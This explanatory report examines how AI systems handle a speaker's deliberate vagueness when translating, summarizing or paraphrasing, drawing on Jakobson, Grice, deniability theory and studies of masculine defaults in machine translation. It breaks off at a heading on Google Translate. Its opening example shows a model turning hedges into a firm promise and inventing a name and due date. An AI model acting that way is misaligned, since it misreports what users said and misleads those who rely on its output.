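# Keeping a Speaker's Deliberate Vagueness When AI Translates, Summarizes or Paraphrases

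## What speakers leave unsaid, and why a translation or summary may have to say it

Speakers are deliberately vague when they choose to leave a detail open, such as a person's gender, who did something, how sure they are, or how much they are promising. Interpreters, translators and editors have always had to deal with such gaps, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the same work. When an LLM translates a message, summarizes a meeting or rewords a draft, it can add a detail that the speaker left out, either because the new language or format requires it or because the model supplies it without being asked.

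In the message "A friend may be able to help; they will try to call," the writer gives neither the friend's name nor gender. "May be able to" and "will try to" are hedges, phrases that weaken a claim or promise. If the friend tries to call and fails to get through, nobody has broken their word. The writer has left out four details: gender, identity, degree of certainty, and commitment, meaning what others can hold a speaker to afterwards.

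An ordinary Italian translation would be "Un amico potrebbe essere d'aiuto; cercherà di telefonare." It keeps both hedges, since *potrebbe* means "might" and *cercherà di* means "will try to". But the friend now reads as a man, because Italian has *amico* for a male friend and *amica* for a female one, and the translator had to choose between them.

A one-line summary in a phone notification might be "Friend will help and call." The friend still has no name or gender, but the summary presents a possibility as a promise. A task list can distort the message more. If the app requires an owner and a due date for every entry, the model may produce "Marco: phone about helping, Thursday", with a name from an earlier message and an invented day. The model has then resolved, or filled in, all four withheld details. Preserving a detail means leaving it as open in the output as it was in the source.

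### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In everyday use, "vague" covers several things that linguists and philosophers keep apart. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings. In British English, for example, "call" can mean a phone call or a visit, and translating it as *telefonare* removed the second meaning. A word is vague, in the strict sense, when it has a single meaning with no sharp boundary. Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, quotes an influential test from the philosopher Paul Grice, by which a word is vague if people sometimes do not know whether it applies, for reasons other than ignorance of the facts. For example, people may know that someone lent a map and still not know whether that counts as "help".

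A word is underspecified, or general, when its meaning is clear but leaves some detail out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase is clear but does not specify which sister. "A friend" leaves gender open in the same way, and most of the details that speakers hold back are left out like this.

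Lanius examined nine arguments for the usefulness of strict vagueness and found none of them conclusive. When a vague word did help people, the benefit usually came from another property of the word, often its generality. For example, "many" takes less effort to process than "324,542", but this can be explained by its being shorter, simpler and less specific. If Lanius is right, a translator who wants to keep a speaker's reticence needs an equally general word, and need not worry much about reproducing the original's exact fuzziness. This report still uses "deliberate vagueness" in its everyday sense, which covers all three kinds of openness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) also groups ambiguity and strict vagueness together, because an LLM that picks one reading of a contested term does much the same harm in either case.

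### What a language obliges its speakers to say

The linguist Roman Jakobson's *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) gives the classic account of why translations add what the original leaves unsaid. He argued that any language can express any fact, if necessary with a borrowed word or a roundabout phrase, but that languages differ essentially "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey".

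His example is "I hired a worker". A Russian translator needs to know whether the hiring was completed, because the verb form depends on it, and whether the worker was a man (*rabotnik*) or a woman (*rabotnitsa*). Jakobson remarks that asking the English speaker about the worker's sex may seem "irrelevant or indiscreet", but a Russian speaker has to specify it to finish the sentence. A point like this, where the target language or format requires a detail that the source does not give, is a forced choice.

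Russian can also omit details that English requires. The Russian sentence does not show whether the speaker "hired" or "have hired", or whether it was "a" worker or "the" worker, so anyone translating it back into English has to guess. Jakobson thought that an isolated sentence translated back and forth often enough could lose its original content entirely, and he cited a colleague's comparison with a series of bad currency exchanges. More context reduces the loss.

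Grammatical number works like gender. Some languages have one plural for exactly two and another for more than two. A translator putting "She has brothers" into such a language can pick one plural or write the equivalent of "She has either two or more than two brothers". The longer version leaves the number open, but readers will wonder why anyone is being so careful about a detail the English speaker didn't mention.

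English also requires details that speakers of other languages can leave out. Italian speakers can say *Ha telefonato*, "has phoned", with no subject, and an English translator has to supply "he", "she" or "they". Japanese speakers leave out subjects even more freely. Other languages require speakers to show how they know something. In Turkish, a past-tense verb normally takes one ending for an event the speaker presents as directly known (*geldi*, "came") and another for an event the speaker heard about or inferred (*gelmiş*, "came, apparently"). If an English-speaking informant writes "he came" without revealing the source of the information, a Turkish translator normally has to choose between these endings and so indicate what kind of source it was.

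Jakobson also noticed that translation is harder when the target language has a grammatical category that the source language lacks, because the translator must find information that the original may not contain. When the target language lacks a category, the translator can make up for it with ordinary words, as "two brothers" does for the special two-person form of Old Russian.

### Forms, length limits and paraphrase

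A required field on a form, like an obligatory grammatical ending, forces a writer to specify something the speaker may have left open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention systems that sort gender-neutral names into "male" and "female", and a tax assistant on the US Internal Revenue Service website that asks people yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". An unusual case has to go into one box or the other, and afterwards nobody can see that it was unusual. Unlike a grammar, a form is easy to change, and adding a "not stated" option removes the forced choice.

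Length limits have a less direct effect. No limit requires a summary to give the friend's gender, but hedges take up room. Suppose the summary of the message is limited to five words. "Friend will help and call" fits but overstates both the help and the call. "Friend may help, may call" also fits and keeps the doubt, but it drops the friend's promise to try. This second mistake is over-neutralizing, which means making the output vague where the source was specific. With only five words, the model has to select what to leave out.

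Paraphrase is different because it does not force the model to specify what the writer left unsaid. Jakobson counted rewording within one language as a kind of translation, and he warned that synonyms are rarely complete equivalents, so some drift in meaning is hard to avoid. But the model can always keep the writer's own words. If a model asked to reword the English message changes "may be able to help" to "will help", English grammar did not require the change, and unless the user asked for a firmer tone, it came from the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest one cause, which is that developers train LLMs to come across as helpful, confident and decisive. This may make them favour a definite answer even where no form or label set requires one.

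### Why speakers hold details back

The most obvious reason is privacy. The writer of the message may not want the reader to know that the friend is a woman, or may want to make the friend harder to identify.

Another reason for vagueness is honesty about evidence. Grice described conversation as governed by maxims, including to be as informative as the occasion requires and to say nothing without adequate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that these two can conflict. A writer who doesn't know whether the friend can help must either tell the reader less than they want or overclaim, and "may" is the honest choice. The writer doesn't know the outcome, but deliberately avoids sounding surer than the evidence allows. *Explaining vague language* (2024) also discusses an account on which imprecise words can carry more information than precise ones, which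 is hard to reconcile with Lanius's verdict. For example, a listener who hears that a crowd was "around 100" can infer that 95 is more likely than 60, but can't infer this from "between 50 and 150".

Vagueness can also make agreement possible. Diplomats draft open clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same text, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues see a similar use in the slogan "we are the 99%", which people angry about debt, housing or wages could all chant. They argue that if the meaning is fixed, the parties may find out that they never agreed. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), ambiguous wording lets lawmakers put off disputes over details and leaves judges and agencies some discretion, though it may also let officials enforce a rule selectively. Andreas Blume and Oliver Board's *Intentional Vagueness* (2014) reaches a compatible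 result with a game-theoretic model in which senders often choose messages less precise than they could. In stable equilibria, they do so more as their interests diverge from the receiver's. Having to use a vague language can leave people better off, because it softens the conflict.

Speakers sometimes use vagueness to manipulate. Justin D'Ambrosio's *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) describes a move he calls pied piping, in which a speaker leaves several readings open, watches how the audience reacts, and only then commits to the reading the audience liked. The audience believes it agreed with a definite claim, but the speaker had not yet made one.

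Deniability has the most worked-out theory. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech*, asked in 2008 when a veiled message pays. Their driver, stopped for running a red light, can keep quiet, offer the officer money outright, or hint that the matter could be settled on the spot. A share *q* of officers are honest. The bribe costs *c*₀, the ticket *c*₁ and an arrest *c*₂, in rising order. A corrupt officer responds to a hint once it passes a fairly low threshold of directness. An honest officer, who would have to prove the attempt in court, makes an arrest only above a higher threshold. The driver's expected cost is then:

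- *c*₁ for a remark below both thresholds
- *q*·*c*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*c*₀ for a remark between them
- *q*·*c*₂ + (1 − *q*)·*c*₀ for a remark above both

Suppose half the officers are honest, the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200, and an arrest costs the driver the equivalent of $5,000. Silence then costs $200, while a hint costs $125 on average and an open offer $2,525. The hint is cheapest only because honest and corrupt officers have different thresholds. In the simplest version of the model, where both react alike, the driver does best with either silence or an open offer. A translator who renders the hint as a plain offer pushes it over the upper threshold and raises the driver's average cost from $125 to $2,525.

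Pinker and colleagues apply their reasoning about bribery to a diner angling for a table and to someone inviting a friend upstairs, where the penalty is embarrassment. They argue that people hint even when the hint fools nobody because explicit words create common knowledge, in which each person knows what was meant, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people can carry on as friends after a transparent hint and a polite refusal, but after an explicit proposition they cannot pretend it never happened. People who were not present can also understand explicit words and repeat them accurately, while a hint depends on tone and setting. This matters for summaries, whose readers were not present. Their account is a theory with testable predictions, and the paper reports no experiments.

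The philosopher Sam Berstler puts more weight on social custom in MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (April 2026). In one example, Linda looks pointedly at Brad, who has leaked company information, and tells a meeting that she knows no one would ever dream of leaking. Several people in the room understand what she means, but she could still deny it. Berstler says the group has two tracks of conversation, an official one that stays courteous and an unofficial one for hostilities, and that by staying on the unofficial track Linda signals that she will keep the fight limited. Minutes that record "Linda accused Brad of the leak" would convey her meaning accurately but move the accusation onto the official track.

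Artists leave things open because the openness is part of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a line spoken by an archduke in a Thomas Pynchon novel, about beaters who drive animals toward hunters "who are waiting to shoot them". The joke is that "them" could mean the animals or the beaters, and a translator into a language with different pronouns for the two would have to choose one and lose the joke. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also worry that if later editions reuse a translation that settled on one reading, readers may come to treat that reading as the text.

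### Telling deliberate omissions from incidental ones

Every sentence leaves out far more than it states. A speaker who mentions "a friend" without specifying the person's height, age or hair color is not being evasive. An omission is incidental when the detail did not matter to the speaker or the speaker did not know it, and deliberate when the speaker left it out on purpose.

*Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely with natural language, distinguishes two reasons people leave details out of requests to computers. Some expect the listener to infer the detail. A diner who orders filet mignon, for example, does not say "cooked" but will send it back if it comes raw. Others would accept any reasonable choice, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". Deliberate vagueness is a third case, in which the speaker cares about the detail and wants nobody to fill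 it in.

Readers have some clues that vagueness is deliberate. A writer who mentions a friend once without giving their gender has done nothing unusual, but one who keeps writing "my friend" and "this person" for a page, where "he" or "she" would be shorter, probably doesn't want to reveal the friend's gender. Singular "they" is weaker evidence, since many people use it routinely and for some people it is their pronoun. A hedge that appears every time the claim does is probably not a habit of style. Readers also expect deliberate omissions in a lawyer's letter, or in a message about a source who fears reprisals.

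These clues are often missing, and deniability more or less depends on that, because a speaker could not plausibly deny a deliberate omission that looked different from an accidental one. Pinker and colleagues point out that the driver's hint protects him only because innocent drivers make the same remarks. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, compares the hearer to someone holding a lottery ticket. Someone with one ticket among millions can be almost certain it will lose without knowing that it will, and a hearer can likewise be almost certain what a speaker intended without being in a position to know.

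Sometimes there may be no fact about exactly what a speaker meant. *Underspecification and Communication* questions the assumption that a successful speaker always has some particular content in mind to share. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), on the double meanings of words in talk about AI, calls wording "strategic" because of its foreseeable effects and the incentives that reward it, whether or not anyone consciously meant to deceive. A company's press office, for example, may have used a convenient phrase for years without anyone deciding to be vague. A model that receives one pasted sentence has less to go on than someone in the conversation, because it lacks the tone of voice and the history between the people involved.

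### Possible responses

Faced with the friend in the Italian message, a translator or a model can do one of five things:

- **Neutral wording:** write *una persona amica*, "a friendly person" or "a friend", where the feminine ending belongs to the word *persona* and gives away nothing about the friend.
- **Several versions:** show the sentence with *un amico* and again with *un'amica*.
- **A question to the user:** ask whether the friend is a man or a woman, which takes time, as Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, note of clarifying questions generally, and which the user may be unable or unwilling to answer.
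- **A translator's note:** choose a form and add that the original does not give the friend's gender.
- **A guess:** write *un amico* and leave it at that.

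## Gender left open in English, translated into languages that mark it

When an English sentence does not give a person's gender, most machine translation systems assign one, and they assign the masculine far more often than the feminine. Researchers call this the masculine default. The remedy they have studied most is gender-neutral translation, which avoids marking gender where the source leaves it open and keeps it where the source states it. Keeping stated gender matters just as much, because neutralizing every sentence would delete gender that a speaker chose to mention.

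### How gender spreads through a sentence

In a language with grammatical gender, every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine, and other words change their form to match, which linguists call agreement. The class of a word like "table" is arbitrary, but words for people normally follow the person's gender. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) gives the example "I am happy", which an Italian man would say as *sono contento* and an Italian woman as *sono contenta*.

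The European Parliament sentence "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law" shows how gender marking differs between languages. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) compare the official translations with gender-neutral ones they commissioned from three professional translators per language.

| Language | Official version | Neutral versions |
|---|---|---|
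| Italian | *I pensionati sono favorevoli…* | *Le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"); *Chi percepisce una pensione* ("those receiving a pension"); *Le persone in pensione* ("retired people") |
| Spanish | *Los pensionistas están a favor…* | *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("there are pensioners who are in favour"); *Quienes reciben pensiones* ("those receiving pensions"); *Las personas pensionistas* ("pensioned people") |
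| German | *Die Rentner begrüßen…* | *Die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement"); *Die Personen im Ruhestand* ("persons in retirement"); *Pensionierte Menschen* ("pensioned people") |

In Italian, the article *i* and the ending of *pensionati* are masculine, while *favorevoli* has the same form for everyone. In Spanish, *pensionistas* fits both men and women, and only the article *los* is masculine. In German, the article fits everyone, but the noun *Rentner* is masculine and has a feminine counterpart, *Rentnerinnen*.

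Most of the neutral versions use a word like *persone* or *Menschen*, as *una persona amica* did for the friend in the Italian message. One of the Spanish translators dropped the article instead, which weakened the claim from "pensioners are in favour" to "there are pensioners who are in favour". The translator kept gender open by making the sentence vaguer about how many pensioners agree.

The official versions are less definite than *un amico* for "a friend". In all three languages the masculine plural also covers mixed groups, and many readers will take *i pensionati* to include women. Savoldi and colleagues still count the masculine plural as gendered, because replacing such masculine generics is a main aim of neutral language. But if a speaker is trying to hide one person's gender, a masculine plural reveals much less than a masculine singular.

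### Recognizing open gender without keeping it open

Savoldi and colleagues built the test set mGeNTE from Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. It extends GeNTE, an earlier English–Italian set, to Spanish, German and Greek. It has 6,000 entries, 1,500 for each of the four target languages. Half of the English sentences leave gender open, like the one about pensioners. The other half specify it, as in "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance", where a translator should use the masculine. Each entry has a gendered translation and at least one neutral translation for comparison.

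The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). Every prompt described the task and gave four worked examples, two gendered and two neutral. Across four settings, the researchers added a system prompt casting the model as a specialist in gender-neutral language, a list of guidelines for neutral wording, both, or neither.

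The model first had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral", then translate it. This let the researchers score separately whether the model recognized that gender was open and whether it could keep it open in translation.

The models labelled sentences well, with scores from 0.88 to 0.94 when averaged over languages and prompts, where 1 is perfect. They also translated sentences with stated gender correctly almost every time, but did much worse on sentences that left gender open. A model often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then gave it a gendered translation. For many combinations of model and language, the label and the translation agreed less often than chance would predict. Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of correct neutral translation. The Greek result fits with weaker translation into Greek overall, but the models' Italian was otherwise good.

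Larger models generally did better, and they gained the most from the longer prompts. Qwen 2.5 72B did best. Without the system prompt and the guidelines, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models. All the prompts in the study explained the task and showed examples, so a user who just pastes in a sentence and asks for a translation gives the model less guidance than any prompt tested.

#### How far to trust the scores

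Neutral translations are hard to score because a sentence can have many acceptable ones. When three translators neutralized the same 200 sentences, they produced identical solutions in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. The researchers therefore used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. It labeled each phrase that referred to people as masculine, feminine or neutral, and classified a translation as neutral only if every such phrase was neutral.

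On 1,000 model translations that native speakers had labelled by hand, the judge gave the right verdict 92% of the time. It was most accurate in Spanish (96%) and least accurate in German and Greek (89% each). That error rate could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but it could not produce a gap as wide as the one between labelling and translating.

#### Why the label does not help

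To see which parts of the prompt mattered, Savoldi and colleagues applied an attribution method to Qwen 2.5 72B. Such methods estimate how much each input token, a word or piece of a word, contributed to a stretch of output. Here the contribution of token *i* to the output from position *a* to position *b* was

*s*(*i*, *a*:*b*) = | **e***ᵢ* · ∇ (ℓ*ₐ* + … + ℓ*_b*) |

where **e***ᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, ℓ*ⱼ* is the model's raw score for the output token at position *j*, and ∇ measures how those scores would change if **e***ᵢ* changed slightly. The researchers then counted how often each part of the prompt appeared among the ten tokens with the highest contributions.

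When the model wrote its label, it drew mainly on the task description and surprisingly little on the sentence it was labelling, except for words such as "he" and "her" in sentences that stated a gender. The researchers concluded that the model detects gendered words and assumes neutrality when there are none. This works well on mGeNTE, whose open sentences contain no such words by design. But a model that works this way cannot distinguish a writer who is hiding a friend's gender from one who had no reason to mention it.

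The model drew on the guidelines and the neutral example translations when it wrote the translation. Its own label, "neutral", contributed about as much to gendered translations as to neutral ones, so the label did not appear to affect which kind it produced. The evidence comes from only one model, and the researchers computed the contributions over whole translations, which could hide an effect on the one or two words that carry gender. Still, it suggests that showing a model examples of neutral sentences will do more good than asking it to think about whether gender is open. Training can supply such examples in bulk, as a later section discusses.

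### "I" and "they"

Parliamentary sentences are hard to neutralize because one sentence may refer to people in several places, and a single masculine ending makes the translation gendered. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, suspected that this difficulty explained some of the earlier failures on GeNTE. They set an easier task, in which the only words that had to be made neutral were adjectives that usually have a neutral synonym in the target language.

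The data came from 21 systems that took part in a test at WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual machine translation competition. The systems translated short dialogues containing 17,966 adjectives into Icelandic, Czech and Spanish. The dialogues came in pairs that differed only in whether the text revealed the gender of the person described. For example, "'I think I'm stubborn,' she said" shows that the speaker is a woman, while "'I think I'm stubborn,' I said" leaves the speaker's gender open.

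From these pairs the researchers calculated what they call the gender-neutral response:

Δ*N* = *N*(open) − *N*(known)

Here *N* is the share of adjectives that the system translated neutrally, first for the dialogues with open gender and then for those with known gender. Subtracting the second share corrects for the neutral adjectives that systems often produce by chance. Even where the English gave the gender, 39% of the Spanish adjectives and 19% of the Czech and Icelandic ones were neutral, mostly because the system chose an adjective with the same form for every gender. Only a share above that level indicates that the system reacted to the missing gender.

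Dawkins and colleagues found five kinds of neutral translation in the output:

| Strategy | Spanish ("fit") | Czech ("nonsensical") | Icelandic ("cautious") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective with one form for men and women | *fuerte* | *absurdní* | *varkár* |
| Neuter ending | not available | *nesmyslné* | *varkárt* |
| Another part of speech | *en forma* ("in shape") | *nemám smysl* ("I make no sense") | *á varðbergi* ("on guard") |
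| English word left in place | *fit* | *nonsensical* | *cautious* |
| New or combined ending | *musculos(o/a)* | *nesmysln(ý/á)* | *huglítil(l)* |

Some of these strategies preserve a speaker's reticence better than others. *Fuerte* and *en forma* are ordinary Spanish, and a reader would not notice anything missing. The neuter in Czech and Icelandic does not usually apply to people. A combined ending such as *(o/a)* is conspicuous, and it still indicates that the person is either a man or a woman.

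When the gender was open because the speaker said "I" or "you", the share of neutral forms changed by no more than 3 percentage points for any of the 21 systems in any of the three languages. Most systems used more masculine forms instead. One system translating into Icelandic used the masculine for 46% of adjectives when gender was known and 65% when it was open, while its feminine forms fell from 36% to 19%. GPT-4 was an exception in Icelandic, where it used somewhat more feminine forms.

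The researchers also tried dialogues in which the narrator avoids "he" and "she", as in "'I think I'm cautious,' they said to the nurse." This time five systems used gender-neutral wording more often. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, had the largest increase, from 22% neutral to 40% in Icelandic. Aya23, also in Icelandic, and three systems in Czech rose by 7 or 8 percentage points. No system showed this effect in Spanish.

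Claude's improvement came almost entirely from combined endings. The smaller responses are based on few examples. Each system translated only 176 sentences with "they", so 7 points is about 13 sentences.

Dawkins and colleagues call "they" active ambiguity, because the writer could have used "he" or "she" and did not. "I" and "you" are ambiguous by omission, since English has no gendered form to avoid. The vagueness is more likely to be deliberate with "they", but "I" can also hide gender on purpose, so a system that makes an effort only for "they" would miss some deliberate cases. For example, an anonymous first-person complaint may not reveal the writer's gender in English, but a single *cansada* ("tired", of a woman) in the Spanish translation could rule out half the suspects.

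The researchers also added adverbs that people associate with men or women, such as "brusquely" and "gently", to sentences that left gender open. In Czech, Claude 3.5 used masculine adjectives 64% of the time with no adverb, 78% with a stereotypically male adverb and 48% with a stereotypically female one. The neutral share stayed at 16% or 17% throughout. The researchers infer that systems choose the adjective first and its ending second. If so, a system translating into Spanish has already chosen between *musculoso* and the gender-neutral *fuerte* before it selects a gender.

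Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, ran a similar comparison with job titles on widely used tools. They wrote 510 English sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work" and translated them into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch with DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the smaller EuroLLM. On average across Greek, German and Spanish, GPT-4o translated 77% of the people as men, and DeepL and Google Translate about 70%.

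In 30 of the sentences, "their" replaced "the", as in "The assistant finished their work". The researchers considered only a neutral translation correct for these. In Greek, German and Spanish, no system gave neutral translations for more than 7% of them, and GPT-4o gave none.

GPT-4o's results were different in Dutch, where most job titles apply to anyone. It produced a neutral translation for 75% of the ordinary sentences and 70% of those with "their". Since the model was the same, the target language's grammar and vocabulary must account for much of the gap. DeepL and Google Translate still made most of the Dutch "their" sentences masculine.

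### What newer systems do

The models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations old. In later tests, systems follow stated gender more reliably and some of the best no longer favour men overall, but systems still choose a gender for nearly everyone.

The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 round of the same competition. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) tested 40 systems translating 1,000 first-person Amazon product reviews into Russian and 35 translating them into Serbian. Only 15 reviews explicitly revealed whether the writer was a man or a woman. In both languages, a past-tense verb usually shows the writer's gender. "I bought this" becomes *kupio sam* in Serbian if the writer is a man and *kupila sam* if she is a woman.

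A program found the words that referred to the writer and classed each review as masculine, feminine, mixed, or without any gendered word. The gender score of a system is then

100 × (masculine reviews − feminine reviews) / all reviews

so that 100 means every reviewer became a man and −100 means every reviewer became a woman. The average was 34 for Russian and 39 for Serbian, and no system leaned toward women overall. Three well-known models came out as follows:

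| System | Language | Masculine | Feminine | Mixed | No gendered word found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russian | 499 | 482 | 3 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Serbian | 483 | 515 | 1 | 1 | −3.2 |
| Claude 4 | Russian | 590 | 386 | 4 | 20 | 20.4 |
| Claude 4 | Serbian | 604 | 390 | 5 | 1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Russian | 607 | 374 | 1 | 18 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Serbian | 601 | 394 | 4 | 1 | 20.7 |

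Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost perfectly balanced by this measure, but so would be a system that invented a gender for every reviewer at random. Gemini guessed from what people had bought. In Russian it scored 71 for car products and 74 for musical instruments, against −77 for baby products and −73 for beauty products. These guesses happened to cancel out over the ten product categories that the researchers had chosen.

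This kind of balance doesn't help someone who wants to keep their gender private. Across all systems, only 1.6% of the Russian reviews and 0.5% of the Serbian ones contained no gendered word that the program found. Even some of those may not have been neutral, since Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski did not check them and the program missed about a quarter of the gendered words in Russian.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) also reports a systematic preference for masculine forms. The study used 1,827 sentences about people's occupations, translated into Spanish and French from Basque, which has no grammatical gender and does not distinguish "he" from "she". It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, along with older models and commercial services. The three named models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimum reasoning,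 so the latest models, or the same ones given more time to reason, might do better.

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (November 2026) separates two abilities that gender-neutral translation requires: using gender cues in the surrounding text, and avoiding a default gender when there are none. Of the models it compares, TowerPlus, which is specialized for translation, was the best at using cues but also had the strongest masculine default, with 89% to 93% masculine forms depending on the language. Training for translation seems to have taught the model to override its default when the source indicates gender, without weakening the default itself.

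Rescigno and colleagues found a similar pattern in Italian with two older systems, TowerInstruct and mBART. Under their ConGA guidelines, annotators mark each person's gender in the English text and each gendered word in the translation, so a program can match them. When the English stated a gender, TowerInstruct got it wrong only 8 times, each time using the masculine for a woman. When the English left gender open and the Italian marked it, TowerInstruct chose the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, and mBART chose them 221 and 29 times.

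TowerInstruct gave the same person two genders in one sentence. Its Italian translation of "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice" used *asciutta*, the feminine form of "dry", and *bravo*, the masculine form of "good". The model apparently picked a likely ending for each adjective without assigning the person a gender.

Rescigno and colleagues trace the masculine default to training data in which references to men predominate. Human translators contributed to this imbalance. The official Europarl translations of mGeNTE's open sentences contain many masculine generics, and Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski note that in their earlier work human translators of product reviews also tended to write as if the reviewer were a man. *FairQE* (2026) reports that the usual automatic quality scores do not sufficiently favour neutral translations of sentences with open gender, so these scores give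 developers little warning of the problem.

Explicit instructions can help. When Dawkins and colleagues informally tried Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT, a plain request produced masculine translations. Telling the models to consider gender produced masculine and feminine versions, and adding that gender is not binary produced neutral ones. A person who knows enough about the target language to ask can get a neutral translation. But many people use machine translation because they don't know the language, and they won't find out that the translation has stated a gender the speaker left open.

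### Is neutral wording too clumsy?

Some object that gender-neutral translation sounds stilted, and Dawkins and colleagues concede that forcing neutrality can make a translation less coherent and less faithful. The loss depends on the sentence and the language. "I am happy" loses nothing in Italian, because *felice* means the same as the gendered *contento* and has one form for everyone. A neutral translation of the pensioners example needs an extra word or two.

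Gender is much harder to leave open in Russian and Serbian. In a review that says "I bought", "I tried" and "I returned", every verb needs a new construction. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski say neutral writing is difficult in these languages, though sometimes possible. Common workarounds include writing both endings, as in the Russian *был/а* ("was"), and using impersonal sentences.

Clumsy wording is a particular problem when the vagueness is deliberate, because a phrase like *una persona amica* may make readers wonder what the writer is avoiding, as "either two or more than two brothers" does. A writer who doesn't want to attract attention might even prefer a wrong guess at the friend's gender to a phrase that noticeably avoids it, but a system that writes *un amico* without asking takes that decision away from the writer.

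The objection therefore counts against using one neutral formula everywhere, but many sentences can still be kept neutral easily. A translator can first look for an invariable adjective or a rephrased verb, and use double endings only when those fail. If nothing natural is available, showing two versions or asking the user may work better, as the next section discusses.

Neutral wording does the most damage where the source states a gender. The mGeNTE translators also had to neutralize some of those sentences, for contrast. One such sentence begins "It is true that we women are those who suffer most in war zones". An Italian translator wrote *le persone come me*, "people like me", and two of the Spanish translators wrote *las personas de género femenino*, "persons of the feminine gender". The Italian drops the reference to women, which is the point of the sentence, while the Spanish keeps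 it in bureaucratic wording. Both over-neutralize, which the definition of gender-neutral translation already rules out.

### Does it erase people who want their gender marked?

A more serious objection concerns non-binary people, for whom "they" may express their gender identity. Translation scholars distinguish indirect non-binary language, which avoids gendered words, from direct non-binary language, which uses new or repurposed pronouns to make a non-binary identity visible. Indirect language is less controversial but can hide that identity altogether. Savoldi and colleagues, whose test set uses only indirect language, say they do not mean to prescribe it and that it complements other approaches.

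Joke Daems, Cynthia Van Hee and Alicia Van Muylem studied Dutch translations of "they" for the GITT (2026) workshop on gender-inclusive translation. They found 36 places where a form of the pronoun refers to Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education* who uses "they". Netflix's Dutch translators used a non-binary pronoun such as *hen* or *die* in 29 of these places and avoided the issue in the other 7. A machine translation system used an unmistakably plural pronoun in 26, so Cal's mother seems to be talking about several people.

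The researchers then showed 77 Dutch speakers a 90-second scene with one of three sets of subtitles, two using the human translators' pronouns and one using the machine's. Viewers found the machine's version the least suitable. The participants came from the researchers' networks and were mostly young, so older audiences might judge the new pronouns differently. Earlier Dutch research cited in the study found that *hen* as a subject did not make texts harder to understand, but readers found it awkward unless they had been told that the person was non-binary.

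A translation that avoided every pronoun for Cal would lose something that "they" conveys about the character and that Cal wants known. But avoiding pronouns would suit a friend whose gender the writer is hiding. If a Dutch translator used *hen* for the friend, readers might conclude that the friend is non-binary, which the writer never said.

English uses singular "they" both for someone whose gender is left unstated and for someone whose pronoun is "they". *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how well people and language models tell singular from plural "they", puts both uses in a single category, with the examples "our lawyer and their trainees" and "Judith Butler defended their stance". That is sensible for a study of number, but a translator has to separate them. Sometimes the text shows which use is meant, for instance by describing the person as non-binary. If it does not,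 avoiding the pronoun is safer, because a later sentence can still add an identity that the translation left out but cannot make readers forget one it has already given.

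## Showing several translations or asking the user

When neutral wording is clumsy or unavailable, a translation tool can let the user choose, either by showing a version for each gender or by asking which one is right. Google, Apple and DeepL have built such features for some languages. Michal Měchura of the University of Vienna also built them into Fairslator, a web tool he started in 2022 as a personal project.

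Měchura argues in Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation* that when a text lacks the detail needed to choose between translations, the only solution is to ask the user, because no AI, however smart, can guess it. In "she is our new doctor", the pronoun is enough for a system to choose German *Ärztin* (a female doctor) over *Arzt*, but "I am your new doctor" has no such clue. The problem goes beyond gender. French has one word for a river that flows into the sea (*fleuve*) and another for a river that joins a larger one (*rivière*), and an English text often doesn't show which is meant. Měchura is right that better models cannot find information that isn't in the text. But his conclusion assumes that the translation has to include the missing detail, and a neutral wording can often leave it out.

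The friend in the Italian message shows what a tool has to do:

1. Detect that the English leaves the friend's gender open and that the usual Italian word requires it.
2. Find the words that depend on it. Here that is only *un amico*, since *potrebbe* and *cercherà* are the same for men and women.
3. Generate the other version, with *un'amica*.
4. Show both versions, or ask whether the friend is a man or a woman.
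5. Rewrite the translation to match the answer.

A mistake in the first step does the most harm to people who cannot read the target language, because they get no warning.

### Google Translate: one masculine and one feminine version

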